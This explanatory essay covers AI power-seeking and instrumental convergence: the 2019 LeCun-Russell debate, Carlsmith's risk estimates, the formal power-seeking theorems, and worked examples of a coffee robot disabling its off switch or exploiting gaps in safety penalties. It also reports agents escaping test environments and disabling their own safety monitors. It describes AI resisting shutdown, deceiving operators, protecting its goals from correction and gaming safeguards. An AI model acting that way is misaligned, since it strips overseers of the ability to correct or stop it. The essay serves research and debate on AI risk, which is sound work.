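# Would power-seeking sub-goals lead AI to dominate humanity, and would rival AI systems prevent it?

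## The question and the ideas behind it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry that an AI system with an ordinary goal might seek power because power would help it reach that goal. They call this power-seeking, and AI systems that did it could end up in control of humanity. A common reply is that other AI systems would stop them. Several well-known computer scientists argued about both ideas in the comments under a Facebook post in the autumn of 2019, and their exchange contains much of the later debate in outline.

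In 2019, Yann LeCun, then a professor at New York University and Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. It argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. When LeCun posted a link to it, a commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that power and survival help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, supported the objection with the example of a robot that only has to fetch coffee but still has reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out the safeguards, and Zador added that people might also build "protector robots".

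Richard Mallah joined the debate on Russell's side. Francesca Rossi was closer to LeCun's side and described herself as more optimistic than Russell about giving machines human values. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to reply to Russell and later summarised both positions, according to the transcript in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Bengio suspected that the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept, since a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but would not satisfy Russell.

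In this debate, "robot" means any AI system that can act, with or without a body. The fear that robots will turn on humanity is as old as the word. Crawford (2023), who is sceptical of the power-seeking argument, traces it to the Czech play *R.U.R.*, in which the cleverest robot leads a revolt that wipes out most of humanity.

### Goals, power and domination

A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, such as delivering coffee. A *sub-goal*, or instrumental goal, is one it pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a coffee-delivery robot goes to the kitchen because the coffee is there. Neither term implies an inner life. Crawford counts a system as goal-seeking if it can act to bring about some target state of the world, so even a thermostat has a goal by this definition.

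Present-day AI systems mostly get their goals from users, who state them in plain language. A language model on its own is not much of an agent, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how developers can put it inside a larger program. The user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the program carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

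*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals make the same sub-goals useful. A chess program, a coffee robot and a program that computes digits of pi have different goals, but each would fail at its goal if switched off, so each has a reason to stay on. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some sub-goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These sub-goals include surviving, keeping one's final goals unaltered, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources.

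Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. This distinction helps clarify the 2019 exchange, in which LeCun and Zador's article largely denied that machines would have an urge to dominate. Russell was not claiming that they would. His robot had a task but no emotions or survival instinct.

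The two camps agreed more about how intelligence relates to goals than their tone suggested. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence helps achieve goals but never sets them. Bostrom defends nearly the same view, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. LeCun and Zador found this reassuring because machines would then serve whatever goals people set. Bostrom concluded that an extremely intelligent machine could care about nothing except counting grains of sand.

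*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, access, influence or freedom from interference. An agent that controls a company's bank account has more power than one that can only search the web. Tarsney treats power as including many, perhaps all, of the convergent sub-goals, because a system that stays switched on keeps some ability to pursue its goals, and money or information adds to that ability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, and says "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". His examples of unintended power-seeking include a system making backup copies of itself, hacking into extra computing resources, lying to people about its goals and resisting retraining.

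A system is *misaligned* if its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or users intended. An AI accountant that steals from its client, for example, would be misaligned. Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence using a system that trades shares. If it loses money because it misjudged a price, the fault is incompetence, because it was still trying to do what its designers wanted.

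Misalignment need not involve seeking power, either. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends current to only one of them. That could do serious harm, but the system is not trying to get or keep control of anything. The term also covers very small faults. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. So we know rather little about how dangerous a misaligned system is until we know in what way it is misaligned, and how badly.

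*Domination* is a lasting state in which AI systems decide what happens and humans cannot reverse it. AI systems would dominate humanity if they ran the world's factories and armies and no government could switch them off, whereas an agent that took over a laboratory's servers for a weekend would have gained power without dominating anyone. Domination does not require a single ruler. Carlsmith, who uses the term "disempowerment", compares the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or human institution rules it.

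### Two claims that people run together

The 2019 exchange moved back and forth between two claims. The first is that sub-goals would push AI systems to try to dominate humanity, and the second is that other AI systems would stop any that tried.

Thorstad distinguishes several steps in the first claim. Even if power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it, because an agent usually has more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it. Agents that do pursue power may also stop short of permanently disempowering humanity, just as most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world. Tarsney adds that, even if agents tend to seek power by default, the danger depends on developers finding it hard to be confident, before release, that training has removed the tendency.

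An agent that tried to dominate humanity might still fail. Carlsmith treats its success as a further question, which depends on the system's abilities and the strength of the opposition. The second claim, that rival AI systems would prevent domination, is about that opposition. One can take the whole argument seriously without thinking the outcome likely, as Carlsmith does. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

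A person can accept either claim, both, or neither. Russell took the first seriously and called Zador's proposal, protector robots included, "frankly terrifying". LeCun and Zador rejected the first but kept the second as a fallback in case the safeguards failed. Someone could also accept both, and think that capable machines will seek power and therefore obstruct one another. Someone who rejects both might be persuaded by Thorstad that most systems would not seek power, but still doubt that anything could stop the rare one that did. They would then have to rely entirely on building systems carefully.

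Evidence about one claim may reveal little about the other. If agents in a test ignore every chance to gain power, that is some evidence against the first claim, but it doesn't show whether a defence would have stopped them had they tried. If a monitoring system catches every misbehaving agent, that is evidence for the second claim, but we learn little about how often agents would misbehave without monitoring.

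### Defenders, rivals and stalemate

"Other AI systems would stop them" can mean two different things. A *defender* is an AI system that humans build and direct to stop dangerous ones. Zador's protector robots are defenders, as are the defensive systems LeCun proposed in the same thread, which he compared to a police force with jurisdiction over machines only. A *rival* restrains another system only because their goals conflict. For example, when two companies' trading agents compete for the same bargain, each limits what the other can gain. The term *countervailing system* covers both defenders and rivals.

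A defender that works as intended protects people on purpose, whereas a rival protects them by accident, and only while obstructing the other system suits its own goals. Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems might compete or cooperate with one another, and that the dynamics could become quite complex. Cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people they should be serving is called *collusion*.

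The case for defenders also depends less on the first claim than the case for rivals does. A defender could be useful even if hardly any machine ever sought power, as a fire brigade is in a town with few fires. Rivals obstruct one another only if they pursue the same things, so anyone who relies on rivals to keep the peace has already accepted much of the argument that machines will seek power. A defender that turns out to have misaligned goals may still oppose other machines, but it then counts as a rival.

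Among rivals it matters what the conflict is about. Suppose one system tries to maximise the number of paperclips in the world and another tries to minimise it. Their final goals are opposed, and every paperclip is a gain for one and a loss for the other. A paperclip maker and a program that computes pi have no such quarrel. They may want the same electricity, but they could share it, and a new power station would please them both. (Whether they would in fact share is another matter, particularly if each can use as much as it can get.)

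Carlsmith describes a hide-and-seek experiment in which OpenAI rewarded one team of simulated agents for staying out of sight and the other for seeing them. The seekers had been using ramps to get past the hiders' defences, so the hiders learned to take the ramps and lock them in their room, even though the ramps were of no obvious direct use to them. This is a small example of how, when goals are opposed, a system can have reason to take things it does not need so that its opponent cannot have them.

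A *stalemate* is a lasting state in which no system can gain by trying to overpower the others. Two agents that could each wreck the other's servers, but would lose their own in return, would be in a stalemate as long as neither found a way to avoid the retaliation. The stalemate would end if one side gained a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all the others together. Its stability depends in part on the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. Because the definition of a stalemate does not include humans, machines could hold one another in check whether people still governed the world or were in the position of Carlsmith's chimpanzees.

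### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

In 2019 LeCun compared the discussion to arguing about the sex of angels, because nobody had a good design for a machine that could pursue an objective in the real world and come up with new strategies for it. That objection is now out of date. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026, two OpenAI models were given only an objective and took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the better model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. No human or AI defenders were responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better start than the institute had planned. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the length of software tasks that agents can complete, has carried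 a warning since May that its measurements above 16 hours of expert human work are unreliable. Agents have also done damage outside simulations. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in July a group of agents broke out of OpenAI's test environments and attacked the AI firm Hugging Face. Capable agents that sometimes act against their developers' wishes therefore exist, but AI domination of humanity and a stalemate between rival AI systems remain hypothetical.

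## Why a system with a harmless goal might seek power

The argument that machines might dominate humanity begins with ordinary planning. A capable system predicts the results of different plans and picks the one that best serves its goal. Plans in which someone switches the system off halfway through tend to score badly.

Omohundro's "basic AI drives" extend this reasoning to other sub-goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates them with a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. Such a system has reason to collect resources, because a great deal of matter can become paperclips or the means of making them. It also has reason to protect its goal, because it will make fewer paperclips if someone reprograms it to make staples. If its operators specified the goal badly and now want to correct it, the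 system therefore has reason to deceive them or get in their way. Even with a worthy goal, such as curing cancer, a very capable system might kidnap test subjects, or build laboratories until little of the biosphere was left.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same few sub-goals serve most final goals. If so, someone who knows nothing about a system's final goal can still predict part of its behaviour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing against a much stronger chess program, where you can't guess its next move but can be fairly sure it will win. Geoffrey Hinton reduces the list to two sub-goals that he thinks a capable agent would naturally form: staying alive and gaining control.

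Even a system with a modest goal might have a reason to seek power. Bostrom's example, which Carlsmith took up in 2024 in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, is a system whose only task is to make at least one paperclip. After making one, it still can't be completely certain that it has succeeded. More resources would let it check again or make a spare, so it would have a reason to take over the world if doing so had no downside for it.

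### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's coffee robot example is simple enough to work through with numbers. In the 2019 thread, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a robot rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a human who has some chance of switching it off, and a button that lets the robot disable the human. In the version below, the robot can disable the off switch instead, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty and all the figures are illustrative.

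Suppose the robot's only reward is 1 for delivering the coffee, and the human will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee, but disabling the switch reduces its reward by *c*, leaving 1 − *c*. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever *p* is greater than *c*. With *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.01, it gets 0.99 instead of 0.95. In Russell's own version, disabling the switch doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot does better by disabling it if there is any chance of a shutdown.

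LeCun's and Zador's 2019 replies both amount to raising *c*. Zador pointed out that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and LeCun said designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, which here would mean a penalty for interfering with the switch. If *c* rises to 0.2, the robot leaves the switch alone unless the chance of a shutdown is above 20%.

However, the robot will look for the easiest way to lower *p*, and it may have many options. Zador suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. A penalty for harming people would not prevent the force field, so designers would also have to anticipate that and any other method the robot might try.

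Longer and larger tasks can justify more interference with shutdown, even if the chance of a shutdown stays the same. LeCun observed that once the robot has brought the coffee, its reason to preserve itself disappears, which is true of one cup. Now suppose the robot has a standing order for 100 cups, each worth 1, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off for good before the first. Leaving the switch alone is worth 95 on average. If disabling the switch reduces the total by 0.5, doing so is worth 99.5. For a single cup, the same reduction would far outweigh the gain of 0.05.

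None of this amounts to domination, because a robot that disables its off switch gains control of only that switch. The calculation gives it no reason to seek more control unless something else could stop it from getting the coffee.

### What the theorems prove

The coffee robot is a single case, but several researchers have tried to prove something more general. Benson-Tilsen and Soares focus on resources. They imagine a universe divided into regions, each with several possible states. An agent acts in every region, and some actions need resources while others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's final state does not affect the total. We can think of humans as living in such a region.

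The theorems give conditions under which an indifferent agent will still take resources from such a region. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything from the region. Suppose the agent can extract resources from the region in a way that eventually returns at least as much as it uses, as a solar panel does with the energy that went into making it. Suppose also that those resources would allow a result better than *u*. Then every optimal strategy includes taking resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

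Their example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a cell, which ruins the cell permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are three 0s in a region the agent cares about and three cells in a region it doesn't. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one of its own cells to flip another, and gets only one 1. If it burns the three cells in the second region instead, it gets three. In general, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to use up the energy, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in the region the agent doesn't care about, or all but one.

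An agent that gives the region some weight isn't necessarily safe for its inhabitants either. It will turn the region's cells into 1s or burn them, and this may be nothing like what the inhabitants wanted. In this model, an agent trades when trading brings in more than taking by force would. Trade, which some writers had offered as a reason for machines to treat humans well, may therefore protect humans while the two sides are about equally strong. It would no longer protect them if one machine became much stronger than all of humanity.

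Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically easy, and the results depend mainly on their assumptions. The agent finds the best of all possible strategies, which no real system can do. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only awkwardly. The model can include other agents only by assuming that the first one already has some general way of predicting how they will respond, so it is a poor guide to what would happen between rivals.

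### Counting the goals that favour open options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) compared different goals in the same environment to see how many of them make it worthwhile to keep options open.

The setting is the *Markov decision process*, a standard way of describing an agent that makes a series of choices. It consists of situations, called states, along with actions and rules giving the chance that an action in one state will lead to each of the others. These chances don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. A *reward function* gives every state a score, which represents the agent's goal. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward, with a discount rate that sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

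Suppose an agent must go left or right. If it goes left, someone switches it off permanently. If it goes right, it enters a room with three doors, each leading to a different place where it will then stay. The agent is so patient that only the end state matters to it, and the four end states are scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. In six of the 24 possible orders, "off" has the highest score and the agent should go left. In the other 18, it should go right. Going right is best more often because it leads to three of the four end states, not because "off" is unpleasant. With 99 doors, going right would be best for 99% of the possible orders.

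The theorems generalise this counting argument. They consider every way of shuffling a reward function's scores among the states. If the futures open to the agent after going right include a copy of those open after going left, with the same layout but different states, then under certain further conditions at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour going right as favour going left. Turner and colleagues prove a version that covers more environments for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, permanent shutdown is one end state among many, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost ends the game, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of futures open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though very few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

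The same paper gives a measure of power. Roughly, an agent's power in a state is the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result it could achieve from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state and γ is the discount rate, which is close to 1 for a patient agent. *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it, and the fraction in front scales the result to a single step. If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average score of the one state it stays in. In the room with three doors, the agent's power is 3/4, the average of the best of three random numbers.

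In these results, "most reward functions" means most of the ways of shuffling the scores, with each counted equally, but developers don't pick goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They also acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, and describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They had no formal account of when one agent's pursuit of power takes power away from another, which an argument about domination would need.

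Later work removed some of the restrictions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that can be pointed at different outcomes, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of those outcomes. Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards step by step, and lets it rank final outcomes in any way. Tarsney then considers an agent with randomly chosen goals and two options, one of which would let it bring about everything the other would and more. The agent is more likely than not to choose the option with more possibilities. If the extra possibilities would help whatever the agent's goal, as more money or computing power might, it is practically certain to choose that option, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

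Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, while a surviving agent could usually produce the same future by doing nothing, and could also produce others. But Tarsney notes that real choices seldom fit the pattern this well, because most options rule out something the alternative would have allowed. A system deciding whether to spend its budget on computing power or on good relations with its users would gain one kind of power and lose another. Without knowing its final goal, we often couldn't say which it would choose. Tarsney expects the results to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

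So the theorems support the claim that power is useful for most goals. They are much weaker evidence of what a trained, tested and deployed system will do, and Thorstad disputes whether they support fears of catastrophe at all.

### From useful power to domination

Carlsmith's 2021 report is the most explicit attempt to supply the missing steps. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand their situation well enough to work out, about as well as a person could, what would follow from having more computing power or preventing a shutdown. Carlsmith sets out six premises about such systems in the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The last column shows the product of the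 probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
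| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Instrumental convergence matters most in the third and fourth rows. Carlsmith's version of the thesis is that if a system of this kind plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, we should expect by default that it would seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. A system that never did so would have to keep passing over plans that involve power, even when it could see that power would help. Carlsmith thinks training might produce such systems and says this would be very good news, but doubts that it would be easy to rely on.

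Plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power, which is an obvious objection to this argument. Carlsmith answers that this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Most people don't try to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the chance of success is tiny, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People also have roughly similar abilities, and they live under laws and moral rules that discourage many ways of getting power. Whether a machine would show the same restraint depends on how similar its circumstances and motives are to a person's.

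In 2019, LeCun found the premise about faulty objectives hard to believe. He had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell used this as a counterexample. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, but that it had still given that objective to a system that reached billions of people. This is a fair example of competent engineers choosing a bad objective, although Facebook was also able to change it.

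Carlsmith also suggests that people might use systems they don't fully trust because the systems are useful and rivals would use them. His analogy is a group of very clever chimpanzees that will design vaccines or win elections for people in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power given a good opportunity. During a pandemic, people would be under great pressure to use the chimpanzees, and politicians or companies that refused would lose to those that used them. An AI system that would gain influence by being deployed also has reason to behave well during testing, so good test results may be weaker evidence about its goals than they seem.

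Other AI systems could affect the step from $1 trillion of damage to the loss of human control. Carlsmith thinks people might well notice and correct a system that started seeking power, with help from AI systems that still followed instructions. A misaligned system might also have to contend with other misaligned systems. The 40% in the fifth row is a judgement about how often all of this opposition would fail, so a reader who is very confident in defenders or rivals would use a smaller number.

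These probabilities are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith called them rough and unstable when he published them, and by May 2022 he had more than doubled the total. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than is typical at Anthropic, the AI company he was about to join, but he gave no new total. The early premises also look less doubtful than they did in 2021, now that companies sell agents that carry out long plans with little supervision. Setting the first two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the total to only about 10%, because it depends heavily on the later premises.

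### When an attempt would be rational

In the 2021 report, Carlsmith argued that a system with faulty objectives would generally have *some* incentive to gain power. He later decided this was too vague, because a system can have some incentive to seek power and much stronger reasons not to. Starting with *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he set out what would have to be true for a world takeover attempt to be rational from the system's point of view.

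Some of the conditions concern how the system plans. It must be able to compare plans, and its behaviour must result from those comparisons. It must follow through on the plan it chooses, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym. A takeover must also be among the plans it considers. Someone fetching you a coffee probably doesn't think about taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan at once if they did.

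The system must also care at least a little about results in the world, and care about them far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and then be of some use. A robot that has to bring coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting AI systems to have such long horizons is one of the weaker parts of the traditional argument. Companies want systems that can manage a business or a pension fund for years, but it is less clear why anyone would need one that cared about the entire future of the universe.

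In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged that AI agents already met many of these conditions, and that future ones would probably meet them by default because the conditions are much of what makes an agent useful. He was less sure that an agent's incentives would favour a takeover overall. To show how an agent might weigh these incentives, he describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants money that she would have to spend on the run under a false name, how much she minds lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and how bad it would be to get caught.

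Carlsmith gives these factors without a formula, but he assumes that a system would weigh them roughly by expected value. On that assumption, an attempt is rational if

*q* × (*A* − *I*) + (1 − *q*) × *F* > *B*

where *q* is the chance of success, *A* is the value the system places on the situation after a successful takeover, *I* is how much it minds what it would have to do on the way, *F* is the value of a failed attempt and *B* is the value of its best alternative. The coffee robot is the special case in which the attempt always succeeds. For that robot *A* is 1, *I* is the cost *c*, and *B* is 1 − *p*.

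Some invented numbers show how much the chance of success matters. Suppose a system values doing its job at 90, taking over at 100 minus 5 for its objections to the steps required, and a failed attempt at 0. It would need about a 95% chance of success before an attempt made sense. If the chance were only 50%, taking over would have to be worth more than 185 before subtracting the 5, over twice as much as doing its job. If success were certain and the system had no objection to any of the steps, taking over would only have to be worth more than 90.

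Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument relies heavily on that last kind of case. Much of the early literature described a hypothetical superintelligent system with a decisive advantage over everyone else, which could take over easily and in many different ways. Such a system would run little risk of failing. If it had a built-in objection to one method, such as killing people, it could probably find another that the objection didn't quite cover. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough to motivate a takeover, which is why a system that only had to make one paperclip could look dangerous.

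If a takeover would be difficult, whether a system seeks one depends partly on whether it values the kind of takeover it could actually achieve. A person might like to rule a peaceful and flourishing kingdom, but not want to rule it if taking power meant reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. The system may also have other motives that outweigh the benefits of a takeover. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the week with their family. They could make the paperclip more certain by spending a month conquering the world, but they would probably prefer to stay at home.

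These conditions give developers more choices than building a machine that is perfectly trustworthy or one that could never do harm. They can try to change a system's goals, or change its options so that an attempt to gain power is less likely to succeed. Carlsmith points out that societies do both when they teach children not to steal but also lock their doors. He still considers it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage, particularly if AI progress is very fast. Without that advantage, a system might need help from other AI systems with different goals, and would then probably have to share any power they won, leaving less for each. In 2024 Carlsmith noted that the traditional argument had focused much less on this possibility.

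## Why sub-goals might never become a drive to dominate

LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019 that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Russell did not dispute this, because the coffee robot in his example had no such drive either. The comparison does count against the cruder worry that a machine will want to rule once it is clever enough. The argument also depends on nobody deliberately giving a machine that drive. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio thinks the simplest way for an AI system to get a self-preservation goal is for a person to give it one, perhaps someone who values intelligence more than humanity.

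In the comment thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun and Zador answered Russell with several arguments about sub-goals.

### Are sub-goals too weak to matter?

LeCun's first point was that the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. Russell had already replied, in a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, that a robot threatened on its way to the coffee has a reason to deal with the threat immediately. So finishing the task limits how long the incentive lasts, but not what the robot might do before then. LeCun's point still has some force for short errands, since a robot that will be idle in ten minutes has little use for long-term resources such as a power station.

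LeCun also thought that sub-goals influence behaviour much less than built-in drives do. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans and other non-social animals try to dominate? In Russell's calculation, though, a sub-goal matters exactly as much as it contributes to the final goal, which can be a lot. LeCun himself relied on strong sub-goals to explain how laws work, saying that people who fear punishment acquire the sub-goal of not stealing. Orangutans live mostly alone and probably have little to gain from ruling one another, so their behaviour is poor evidence about an agent with a lot to gain. LeCun's argument supports only a narrower claim, that a small built-in aversion can outweigh a sub-goal when the gain is small.

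Zador argued that killing people would hardly ever be the best plan. He compared the murderous coffee robot's plan to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is valid but strange. He suspected that people think of killing because it is a human habit, and added that a real robot would risk retaliation. Russell replied that disabling the human was optimal in the problem as he had set it up, and that changing the problem naturally changes the answer.

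Zador seems right that Russell's toy problem leaves out most of what makes violence a bad plan. But AI systems could dominate people without killing anyone, for example by controlling the money and computers that everybody depends on. Zador's own alternative to violence was a robot that nobody could switch off. His argument therefore gives more reason to think a massacre is unlikely than to think people would stay in control.

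### Safeguards and the gaps in them

LeCun's main argument was that people would build in safeguards. He wrote that building a powerful machine without them would be like building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. Rossi agreed that it would be odd to build a machine that could kill without also teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life.

Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to add each one to the objective, and that companies are under pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell thought developers were already building systems around objectives that leave out things people care about, because the standard approach to AI assumes that the objective is fixed and known. One of his examples was photo-labelling software designed to minimise its total errors. Under that objective, a deeply insulting label can count as no worse than a trivial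 mistake.

The coffee robot example shows how a large penalty can fail. Suppose the robot still gets 1 for delivering the coffee and still has a 5% chance of being switched off, but now loses 100 if it injures anyone. It can also lock the human out of the room, which takes a little effort, counted as a loss of 0.01.

| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.95 |
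| Injures the human | 1 − 100 = −99 |
| Locks the human out | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |

The penalty stops the robot from injuring anyone, but the robot still locks the door. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would make no difference, because locking someone out doesn't count as injuring them.

The designers could add a penalty for locking people out, but the robot may have other methods. Suppose 20 methods would work, and the designers have a 95% chance of having covered each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they missed at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 methods, it is over 99%. A more capable robot can probably think of more methods, so the same rules would protect people less as the robot improved.

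A large penalty does help if the gap is a matter of chance. Suppose a sensor detects only some injuries, and the robot can't tell which. If the penalty is 100, the robot gains from injuring the human only if the sensor misses more than 99.95% of injuries. However, designers can't make the penalty as large as they like. If each trip to the kitchen carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of hurting someone by accident, a penalty of 1,000 makes it better for the robot to stay where it is than to fetch coffee.

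Bengio describes the general problem as pursuing a goal under an approximate safety specification. No problem arises if the system can easily reach its goal without violating any interpretation of the specification. Otherwise it has to search harder, and it is likely to find plans that satisfy the letter of the rules but not their spirit, much as a company's lawyers find loopholes. In the coffee example, suppose the only loophole takes effort worth 0.1. At a 5% chance of shutdown, leaving the human alone is worth 0.95 and using the loophole is worth 0.90, so the robot leaves the human alone. At a 30% chance, leaving the human alone is worth only 0.70, so the robot uses the loophole.

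LeCun did not expect designers to get the rules right the first time. People have been revising laws for thousands of years, and he thought machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. He suggested that if AI systems became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set their objectives, people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives instead. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fake examples, such as fake photographs of faces, and a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

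Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. A model trained against a fixed discriminator tends to settle on one kind of output that the discriminator accepts. A fixed AI judge of good behaviour could have the same weakness, so a system might learn to satisfy the judge instead of behaving well.

LeCun's argument about correction is stronger while developers can still change a system and have time to notice its mistakes. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to correct a superintelligent system. Correction also becomes harder if the system has a reason to protect its present goals, and goal protection is one of the few tendencies that even some sceptics of instrumental convergence accept.

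LeCun has since described a stronger safeguard, telling TIME that designers should hard-wire guardrail objectives so that a system could not produce output that broke them while carrying out a task. He admitted that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, LeCun, by then executive chairman of AMI Labs, told a conference in February 2026 that superintelligence would come, but not through large language models.

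LeCun's machines would still have goals, but guardrails would limit how they pursued them. Hard-wiring might ensure that a machine obeyed its guardrails, but Bengio objects that nobody can fully specify what is unacceptable. For example, a robot that is physically unable to injure people could still lock the door on them. Engineers can't even ensure that current systems obey guardrails, because they design how the systems learn and don't directly design what they do.

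### What the theorems leave out

LeCun and Zador were answering an informal argument. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, responds to the theorems about power-seeking, which look harder to dismiss. Thorstad argues that to support fears of domination, the theorems would have to show that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that they prove much less than this.

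Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent will strip resources from a region it doesn't care about. Thorstad accepts this, noting that people who don't care about the welfare of coffee beans grind them up every morning. But the argument was supposed to apply to a wide variety of agents, including ones that do care about people. In the model, the weight the agent gives each region is an input. If designers gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it from elsewhere.

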